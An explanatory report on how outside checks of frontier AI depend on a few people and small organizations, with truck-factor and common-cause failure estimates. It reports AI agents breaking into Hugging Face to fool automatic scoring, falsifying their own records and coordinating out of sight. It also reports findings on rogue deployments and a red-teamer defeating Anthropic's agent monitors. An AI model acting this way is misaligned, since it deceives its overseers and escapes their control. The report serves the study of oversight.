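# AI safety oversight that depends on individuals and very small organizations

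## Which checks on frontier AI rest on a few people?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies test their own models for faults and dangerous abilities, and most of what the public knows about the risks comes from them. Some of the rest comes from outsiders who test models, write the benchmarks used to compare them, look for flaws, keep records of accidents and read what the companies publish. Some work for governments or large firms, but others work alone or in organizations with a few dozen staff, and it is not obvious who would continue their work if they stopped.

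*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as frontier AI while its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best available. A model can drop out of the category without changing, because newer ones have passed it. Anyone who checks frontier models therefore has to keep testing new ones, since last year's results cover only the models that existed then.

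### Why outsiders check at all

A company that builds a frontier model also runs most of the process for judging it. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work at evaluation bodies, so they have a stake in the matter. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

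Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave testing to a model's developers, even though they know it best. Developers may fail to foresee what their system can do in the outside world, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Developers also want to ship the product, which puts pressure on a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. Outside testers can help with both problems, and there is some evidence that they do. British and American government testers have found safety issues that developers then fixed before releasing the models.

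In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of a series of AI break-ins in the summer of 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman heads Fathom, an organization that campaigns for licensed outside verifiers. The claim is a little too strong for the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because Hugging Face's own security team noticed it. The claim fits Anthropic much better. The company reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time.

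AI companies also seem to be revealing less, though the size of the drop is uncertain. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers' openness, the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria changed for that edition, which also added companies that earlier editions left out. Some of the fall may therefore come from these changes.

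### Five functions

An oversight function is a task that lets people outside a company learn of, or act on, risks from its AI. Five matter here, and they roughly follow the order in which a risk becomes known, from a deliberate test to a careful reader noticing that a company has broken a promise.

The first check is testing models, often before the public can use them. Independent evaluators are organizations outside the AI companies that run these tests or review the companies' safety claims. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For a risk report in the spring of 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its conclusion that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside these companies plausibly had the ability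 and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run without human knowledge.

Test results mean little without a basis for comparison, which benchmarks provide through a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. METR's benchmark rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how the benchmark began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure new models precisely. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so someone has to write harder ones.

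Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, can reveal flaws that a standard set of tasks misses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a single METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That tester was invited, but plenty of red-teaming requires only an account and some ingenuity.

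An incident database is a maintained public record of harms and near-harms caused by AI systems, and other kinds of report serve part of the same purpose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies in its risk report, then called on the companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

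The last function is reading company documents and pressing companies to keep their promises. The documents include system cards, in which a company reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release, and safety frameworks, in which it sets out what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Small qualifications in the wording can matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations, because OpenAI had promised to work with third parties only where it deemed deeper testing warranted, and then only "when available and feasible". One person can do this work. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,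 the newsletter writer thezvi compared the agreements with the pledge and concluded that they were welcome but did not fulfill it.

METR appears in four of these five examples, which overstates its share of the work, since other organizations also do each of these things. Still, METR is doing a lot for an organization that Brundage and colleagues put at roughly 21 to 50 staff in January 2026.

### The rest of the system

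Small outside bodies do only part of the checking. The companies' own safety teams have more staff, computing power and tools than the outsiders who assess the same models. Governments run testing institutes, and new laws are starting to call for auditors. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

No type of auditor does everything well. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares types of auditor on independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. A company's internal auditors have the best access but serve private interests. Public bodies answer to the public but adapt slowly. An auditor selected by the company can be quick and flexible, but has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be selected again. Several small evaluators partly share this problem even when companies don't pay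 them. METR accepts no payment from companies for its reviews, according to its *Featured Research* page, but still depends on them for access.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate, from public information, that "a few hundred full-time employees" outside the companies specialize in safety testing of frontier AI. The estimate includes the government institutes, and Britain's alone reports more than 100 technical staff. The nonprofits must therefore employ a good deal fewer people than the total.

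### What it means to depend on a few people

The fragility of a check depends on more than how many people run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) breaks independent evaluation into three conditions: the freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and the means to keep going over time. An evaluator that is free to publish whatever it finds may still lack the means to operate for another year.

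A provider is a person or organization that carries out an oversight function. METR and a lone researcher who finds flaws in chatbots are both providers.

The truck factor (or bus factor) is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project unable to continue. The term comes from software development and refers to a developer being hit by a truck. A large team can have a lower truck factor than a small one. An evaluator with forty staff has a truck factor of one if only one of them can repair the program that runs all the tests, while a team of three who can all do each other's jobs has a truck factor of three. The fact that one person did a job also doesn't show that nobody else could have. METR, for example, sent one tester to attack Anthropic's monitoring but may well have had others to send.

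Replacement time is how long a function would be missing or degraded before someone else did it equally well. If a well-informed critic stops writing, someone else may publish on the same subject the next day, but it may take a year before anyone spots as much. Two projects can both have a truck factor of one, but the loss would do far less harm if a substitute for the project is already at work elsewhere.

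A common-cause failure is one event that stops several seemingly separate providers at once, as when two backup pumps share a power supply that fails. For AI oversight, the obvious candidate is the loss of a shared funder. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a post on his own blog, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations. He found recurring names on boards and common roots in money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks. He argues that such bodies are not independent enough, which is a separate question from whether they would survive, but the same ties bear on both. How much the ties matter for survival depends on what share of each body's income comes from the same source, which a common origin does not establish.

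Oversight organizations can share a source of access as well as a source of money. OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on the same day in November 2026, and it alone could decide to end access for all four.

### Skill, access and unpaid work

People can be hard to replace for different reasons, including their skill, their access or reputation, and their willingness to work without pay.

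The most familiar form of dependence on a few people is dependence on their skill. Brundage and colleagues observe that the quality of red-teaming depends on who does it, and that many evaluations rely on private prompts and specialist knowledge that nobody has fully written down. When someone with that knowledge leaves, the team keeps their files but loses what they never wrote down. Good notes and a trained colleague can reduce this dependence, but they take time that a small team would rather spend on the next model. AI assistance cannot yet fully replace the missing skill, as the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in found when they had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own.

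Access is different, because the person who has it cannot pass it on. Under the November agreements, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Where it does, an evaluator that loses a team member needs OpenAI's approval for a replacement. Apollo Research, a small nonprofit that specializes in deceptive behavior by AI models, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, so even a few weeks of waiting would take up a fair part of the visit. Contact with OpenAI's staff is also restricted. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if employees who are not on an approved list approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, although OpenAI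 points out that assessors may ask to speak to others.

Evaluators depend on the public for their reputation, much as they depend on companies for access. Reputation matters most where readers cannot check the evidence. On 5 November 2026, after a review of internal data that lasted from August to October, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than would be ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts it. One of Anthropic's co-founders conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details could help others go faster. Fewer people would have had reason to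 believe the same report from a new organization, even one with equal skill and the same documents.

Unpaid work differs from work that the tested company doesn't pay for. METR charges the companies nothing, though it accepts access and free use of their models, and its staff are employees whose jobs someone would fill if they left. When a volunteer who probes chatbots in the evenings stops, nobody advertises a vacancy, and nobody may notice for a while because no payroll records the work. Volunteers can stop for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an illness or a more demanding day job.

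Independent testing can also end because it has become too risky. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models may lose their accounts or face legal threats, and a person without an employer has to deal with those threats alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one proposal, a safe harbour agreement that protects people who test in good faith from legal retaliation and account suspension.

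## How can dependence on a few people be measured?

The most developed measure of dependence on a few people, the truck factor, comes from software engineering, where every change to a program leaves a record of who made it. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) turned the measure from a loose idea into a procedure that a computer can run on a project's history. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) later used this procedure, partly because it had been the most accurate of three such methods in an earlier comparison.

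### Counting the people a project can't lose

The procedure starts with a list of the project's source files, leaving out documentation and code that other projects wrote. It then merges accounts that seem to belong to the same developer ("Bob Rob" and "Bob.Rob", for instance) and traces who has changed each file. The aim is to find the people who could maintain the file from now on, who may not include the person who created it. Each developer gets a score for each file, the degree of authorship (DOA):

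DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes everyone else has made. Creating a file raises the developer's score by nearly as much as making seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, but each one lowers it by less than the one before because of the logarithm. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software, so they may not suit every project.

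A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file. Suppose one developer created a file and has changed it ten times, while a colleague has changed it five times. Their scores are 5.46 and 3.34, so the colleague has only 61% of the creator's score and doesn't count as an author. If the colleague had also made ten changes, they would have 79% of the creator's score, and the file would have two authors.

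Finally, the procedure removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half the files still have an author. The number of developers removed is the truck factor. In a project with ten files, one developer might be the only author of six and a colleague the only author of the other four. Removing the first developer would leave only four files with an author, so the truck factor would be one. If the colleague also counted as an author of two of the first developer's files, six would still have an author and the truck factor would be two. The 50% threshold is an assumption, and always removing the top author is a shortcut that may miss a smaller group whose loss would do the same damage.

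Avelino and colleagues ran the procedure on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It gave a truck factor of one for 45 of them (34%) and two for another 42 (31%). The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had the highest, at 57. But the result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when it left them out.

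The researchers then asked the developers and got usable replies from 62 projects. In 49 of the 58 projects that gave a clear answer, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers. Developers in only 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble, while those in 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. At least two projects had already carried on without their main author. The method seems much better at identifying who did the work than at predicting what happens when they leave.

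### A truck factor for the AI Incident Database

One way to measure dependence on a few people is to find the smallest number who together did half the work. For the AI Incident Database, which a small nonprofit runs, this would be simpler than scoring every contributor on every incident, which would take a lot of data. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) applied the rule to changes in 189.9 million software projects and found that a single developer had made at least half the changes in 96% of them, though 84% of the projects had only one developer.

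In the database's contributor table from July 2026, the lead editor has 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents. "Anonymous" is second, with 934 reports and 156 incidents, and a former data editor is third, with 417 and 93. The totals come from two other sources. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the database's executive director, gave the number of reports as 6,173 in mid-May. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the lead editor's summary of recent additions, put the latest incident number at 1,618 at the end of July.

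3,336 / 6,173 = 54% of reports

902 / 1,618 = 56% of incidents

One person accounts for more than half on either count, so the truck factor is one.

However, the editor's report count is two months newer than the total, which makes his share of reports look too high. His share would fall to half if the database had reached 6,672 reports by mid-July, about 500 more than in May. The database added 148 incidents between May and July, and at its usual ratio of about four reports per incident, two months' growth would be roughly 400 reports. His share of reports was therefore probably still just above half. The incident figure is safer because its total is slightly newer than the editor's count, which makes his share look too low.

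The anonymous reports make only a limited difference. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* shows that splitting one person's work across several accounts makes a project look less dependent on that person than it is. Merging each developer's accounts raised the share of projects that seemed to depend on one developer from 90% to 96%. If the lead editor filed some of the anonymous reports, his share is even higher, but the truck factor can't fall below one.

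Avelino's full method, with each incident treated as a file, might give a different answer. If the lead editor is the only author of the 902 incidents he added and all the others have another author, removing him leaves 44% of incidents with an author, so the truck factor is still one. But if other people knew just 93 of his incidents well enough to count as authors, half the database would still have an author without him, and the truck factor would be at least two. The contributor table has no breakdown by incident, so it can't show which case is true.

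A bigger problem is that submission credits are a poor measure of who is irreplaceable. Anyone can submit a report, and if the lead editor stopped, other people might submit more. The 3,336 reports would also stay in the database. A developer of Kivy, one of the projects in Avelino's survey, similarly complained that the method gave too much weight to existing files and too little to current work. Each person's share of the past year's editing would be a more useful measure for the database than a total going back to 2018.

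The people who review submissions may be harder to replace than those who make them, but the contributor table doesn't cover reviewing. The database's website lists two incident editors, while McGregor's slides name one person as the editing team. Even a count of reviews would miss some of the judgment involved. Atherton describes searching Kosovo's local press, then working backwards through older coverage, after reports of manipulated media around an election there. That search produced more than a dozen of the 148 new incidents. Another editor could have processed the same number of reports that quarter without searching the Kosovo press.

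### Why three providers may be little safer than one

Counting the organizations that perform a function can understate the risk of losing all of them. Suppose three organizations test the same models, and each has a 20% chance of closing within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that all three close is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if they share a funder, one decision could close all three.

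Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian university NTNU, separates the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the parts share that exposes them all to that cause. Examples of coupling factors in the slides include having the same maintenance staff, procedures or location. For evaluators, a funder's change of priorities would be a root cause, and their shared dependence on that funder would be the coupling factor. The distinction is useful because an evaluator can't do much about a funder's priorities but may be able to find a second funder.

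The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each provider's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that stop the whole group, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that provider. With n providers, the probability that all of them fail is approximately:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

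The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that all the providers happen to fail separately. Take p = 0.2, n = 3 and β = 0.3, all invented values. The first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.14³, or about 0.003, so the risk is about 6.3%. That is nearly eight times the 0.8% for independent providers. The same values give the following results for other numbers of providers:

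| Providers | Risk that all fail, independent | Risk that all fail, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.0% |

A second provider lowers the risk a lot even with a shared funder, but a fourth barely lowers it, because the risk can't fall below βp (6% here) however many providers there are. Halving β to 0.15 would bring the risk for three providers down to 3.5%, a much larger reduction than a fourth provider would give.

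A β of 0.3 is high for machinery. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist on which equipment with the worst mark on every item gets a β of 0.3, and the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 0.005 and 0.1. Even with a β of 0.1, the risk for three providers would be 2.6%, about three times the figure for independent failures. A higher β seems plausible for small nonprofits in the same field because they often end up with the same funders, whereas engineers deliberately keep backup equipment apart. But 0.3 is still a guess, and the value could be much lower for organizations with several large, unrelated funders.

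The beta-factor model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause always stops everyone. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the finer alpha-factor model, which uses separate probabilities for events that stop one, two or three components. It can include cases where a shared cause stops two evaluators and the third closes for an unrelated reason. Estimating these probabilities requires records of past failures, which nuclear plants have and AI evaluators mostly don't. The NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful when such information is scarce.

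A different kind of model would better describe a funder that gradually cuts its grants. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) bases its experiments on a model in which all the components undergo the same wear, but each fails only when the wear exceeds its own tolerance. In such a model, an evaluator with a year's reserves would outlast one with a month's, and the first closure would be a warning to the others. The beta-factor model also leaves out cascades, in which one evaluator closes and the extra work exhausts the rest.

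### How long the function would be missing

Replacement time matters as well as the probability of failure, because some functions are much easier to restore than others. Multiplying the two gives the expected time without the function. If the three evaluators with a shared funder would take a year to replace, the expected loss is 6.3% of a year, or about 23 days for each year of operation. With independent evaluators, it would be about 3 days. A function with one provider can be safer than a function with three if the single provider is easier to replace. For example, if a single provider has the same 20% chance of stopping but someone else could take over its work within a month, the expected loss is about 6 days.

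These figures are averages. In most years nothing would go wrong, but in a bad year the function would be gone for twelve months. The calculation also assumes that the function stays intact until the last provider closes, although losing one of three could mean that some models go untested. And it assumes that replacement takes the same time whatever caused the failure. If all the providers closed because a major funder left the field, the organizations that might have replaced them could lose their funding too, so replacement would probably take longer.

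In the NRC's handbook, repair time runs from the discovery of a failure until the component is back in service, which for most purposes means it has passed a test after the repair. By the same standard, an evaluator has replaced a specialist only once the new one can do the job as well as the old one, not on the day the new one starts work. Exposure time, another measure in the handbook, covers the whole period for which a component was out of action, including any time before someone noticed. It would be the better measure for a volunteer whose absence nobody notices for months.

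### Knowledge, permission and trust

All these measures depend on knowing who can do the work, but a record of who did it in the past can miss people who understand a system and include people who no longer do. A developer of the game library libGDX told Avelino and colleagues that the main danger was losing institutional memory, which no automatic system could measure unless all of a project's communication were public. A developer of the programming language Clojure pointed out that even the original author has to approach old enough code with fresh eyes.

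AI may be making authorship records less reliable. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that authorship was decent evidence of understanding when people generally had to write code themselves, but not when an AI agent writes it and a person merely approves it. He draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programmers hold a "theory" of their program, a working sense of why it is built as it is and how it can be changed safely. Wheeler concludes that truck factors for AI-written code are meaningless, and that giving more weight to carefully reviewed changes wouldn't fix them. This goes further than his evidence, since he presents no new data and some reviewers do study the code they approve. But he sensibly proposes testing whether people can predict what the system will do and where they would need to change it. An evaluator could do something similar by having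 a colleague run a full set of tests while the usual person is on holiday.

Sometimes a person with crucial knowledge of a project has never contributed to it. In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), an interview study of companies that use open-source software, an AI engineer described a data-labelling tool that nobody maintained after its developer graduated. Eventually the tool could be installed only with a specific list of software versions that the engineer had saved on a personal computer. A truck-factor calculation would not have counted the engineer, because it scores only people who have changed a project's files.

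The same study found that permissions, as well as knowledge, are often concentrated in a few developers. In Avelino's survey, developers of four projects said that sharing permissions protects against losing a main author. This works when the project controls the permission, but not when the company under test grants it, as OpenAI does when it approves outside assessors.

Trust is even harder to measure because there are no records of it to count. When readers have to take an evaluator's word, as with METR's redacted review of Anthropic, an estimate of how long it would take to replace the evaluator will be too short if it considers only skill, because a replacement would also need time to earn readers' trust.

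## Who tests frontier models from outside the companies?

Independent evaluators usually produce reports on particular models, and METR lists 15 of these since March 2023. It wrote 12 in partnership with the developers and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. In this table, a report on two developers' models counts under both developers.

| Year | Reports | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek or Qwen |
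|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2026 (to November) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of the 15 covers a model from Google or Meta, though other evaluators may have tested those.

METR published fewer of these reports in 2026 but kept testing models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's tests of public models. Eleven people contributed to the work. But METR seems to be putting more of its effort into studying whole companies. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. It considers regular assessments of a company a much more promising way to find misaligned AI (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) than a single assessment when a model comes out.

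Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, arguing that a clever misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. An evaluator who arrives a week before the release would be too late to prevent that harm.

METR's broadest company study is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, and asked the companies how they used AI agents. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

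The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic that spring played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the researcher also found current models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. Taken together, the findings are much less worrying than the monitor results alone but much more worrying than the model results alone.

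Internal data can also change the answer. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model estimated that the company's models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and got 1.9 on the company's own index of benchmarks, because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released, according to Infobae. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. METR's overall estimate is still very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. But METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

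### Three people and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved.

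*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out at OpenAI. Two of them worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and by 16 August they had spent six days there. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free in the analysis, and they value that use at roughly $400,000.

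OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, along with the records of about 1,300 agents. Many of these records were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying about what it had read, but they couldn't rule that out and weren't confident that they would have noticed.

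The investigators were able to check whether OpenAI had given them the right records. For the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described this as a limitation in a draft, OpenAI supplied a broader set, found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in these records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many records were missing.

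About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were impossible by mistake, and were looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, though news reports had commonly described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The researchers also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, in what looked like small experiments.

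About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release. A conventional evaluation before release wouldn't have covered that model.

### What OpenAI's terms left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

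OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the material came from the last week. But OpenAI had already said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and that they kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

This wasn't a full investigation by METR's own standard. The Decoder reported that METR had called for outside experts to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior and search the training data, which METR thought could take weeks or months. The three investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the agreement ruled out studying how training had shaped it.

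The biggest gap concerns OpenAI's own conduct. The company didn't learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, and Forlini quotes its admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The outsiders had no mandate to ask why nobody acted on those signals, though that matters at least as much as what the agents wrote to each other. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't tasked with checking its claims. The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes.

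OpenAI also influenced the text. It could redact any non-public information other than the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and its comments on emphasis and tone led to some edits. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cases they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

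More troublingly, the investigators acknowledge in a footnote to their report that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing the influence, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been different without it.

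The exercise still seems to have had value. OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in, so the likely alternative was only its own report. When the investigators asked, it also gave them four more days and over a thousand more records. The criticism seems right about the questions that the agreement excluded. It is much weaker against the account of what the agents did, because the investigators had most of the evidence on that and could test how complete it was.

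### Working by invitation

The Hugging Face investigators had unusually good access. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with new models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach the company's usage limit, so they can't run large or thorough tests before release.

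A company can relax these limits when it wants to. OpenAI first let the Hugging Face investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, and raised this to 400 million by their third visit, about two weeks later. There were only three investigators, and their case had publicly embarrassed the company. OpenAI might not be able to do the same for every tester before every release, but a low limit is still partly a decision about whose work gets computing power.

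Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows and limited access are "downstream" of the fact that companies share their private models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. The footnote about judgment calls is evidence that even an organization that takes no money from the companies faces this pressure.

The companies also have a large say in how much the public sees. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Six months later, Anthropic redacted the review of its pace much more heavily. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended those redactions, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions." The redactions left METR free to reach its own conclusions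 but prevented it from showing the public all its reasons for them.

An evaluator that falls out with a company can still test its public models, which is how METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen. But it would lose access to the internal models, staff interviews and incident records on which most of METR's notable findings in 2026 were based.

A law could give outside testers a right to examine models, so that they would no longer need a company's invitation. Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill that would require annual audits of AI companies' compliance with their safety practices and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), the strongest proposals of this kind would give auditors access to models before release and the power to question the companies. Auditors with these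 powers would depend much less on the companies' goodwill, but there would need to be enough of them to do all the audits.

METR's review of Anthropic took about 11 weeks and covered only a few questions at one company. At that rate, similar reviews three times a year at four companies would take about 132 weeks of work a year, or two and a half teams working year-round. The real figure could be lower, since METR covered four companies in one exercise for the Frontier Risk Report and would presumably get faster with practice. It could also be higher, because the bill's risk evaluations would cover more than the pace of progress. Irwin reports that the country doesn't have enough people with the right skills for a system this demanding. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a federal bill under which the government would do some of the work until outside auditors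 had enough capacity.

### More money than candidates

METR already has trouble finding people and has grown much less than it would like. It had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, and 35 by the summer. In November, it listed 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams.

The summer figure comes from a Business Insider profile of METR, which 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarized in Chinese. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, said she would ideally make the team many times larger and that METR could raise the money, but that there weren't enough suitable people. Her claim about money is plausible, since METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation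 and safety research*. That is enough to pay about 140 people the top advertised salary for a year, before other costs.

High pay may not be enough because the AI companies want the same people. METR's *Careers* describes the organization's base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but many technology workers also receive shares, which a nonprofit can't offer. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public in what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A researcher who chose METR over Anthropic might give up a great deal of money, even at $503,000 a year.

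METR's hiring process can include a coding test, take-home tasks, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. This seems reasonable for a job that may involve a company's secrets, but it means that replacing anyone who leaves takes longer.

Despite the shortage, between March and June 2026 METR hired researchers from leading doctoral programs and gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors. Experienced people may be harder to find than promising ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses teach some of the skills that auditors need, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about how a company governs itself.

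Each new kind of access also takes people away from other work, such as testing another company's model or investigating the next incident. Irwin mentions an October announcement that six METR staff would work on employee-style terms. That is just over a sixth of METR's staff of 35.

### One small pool of people

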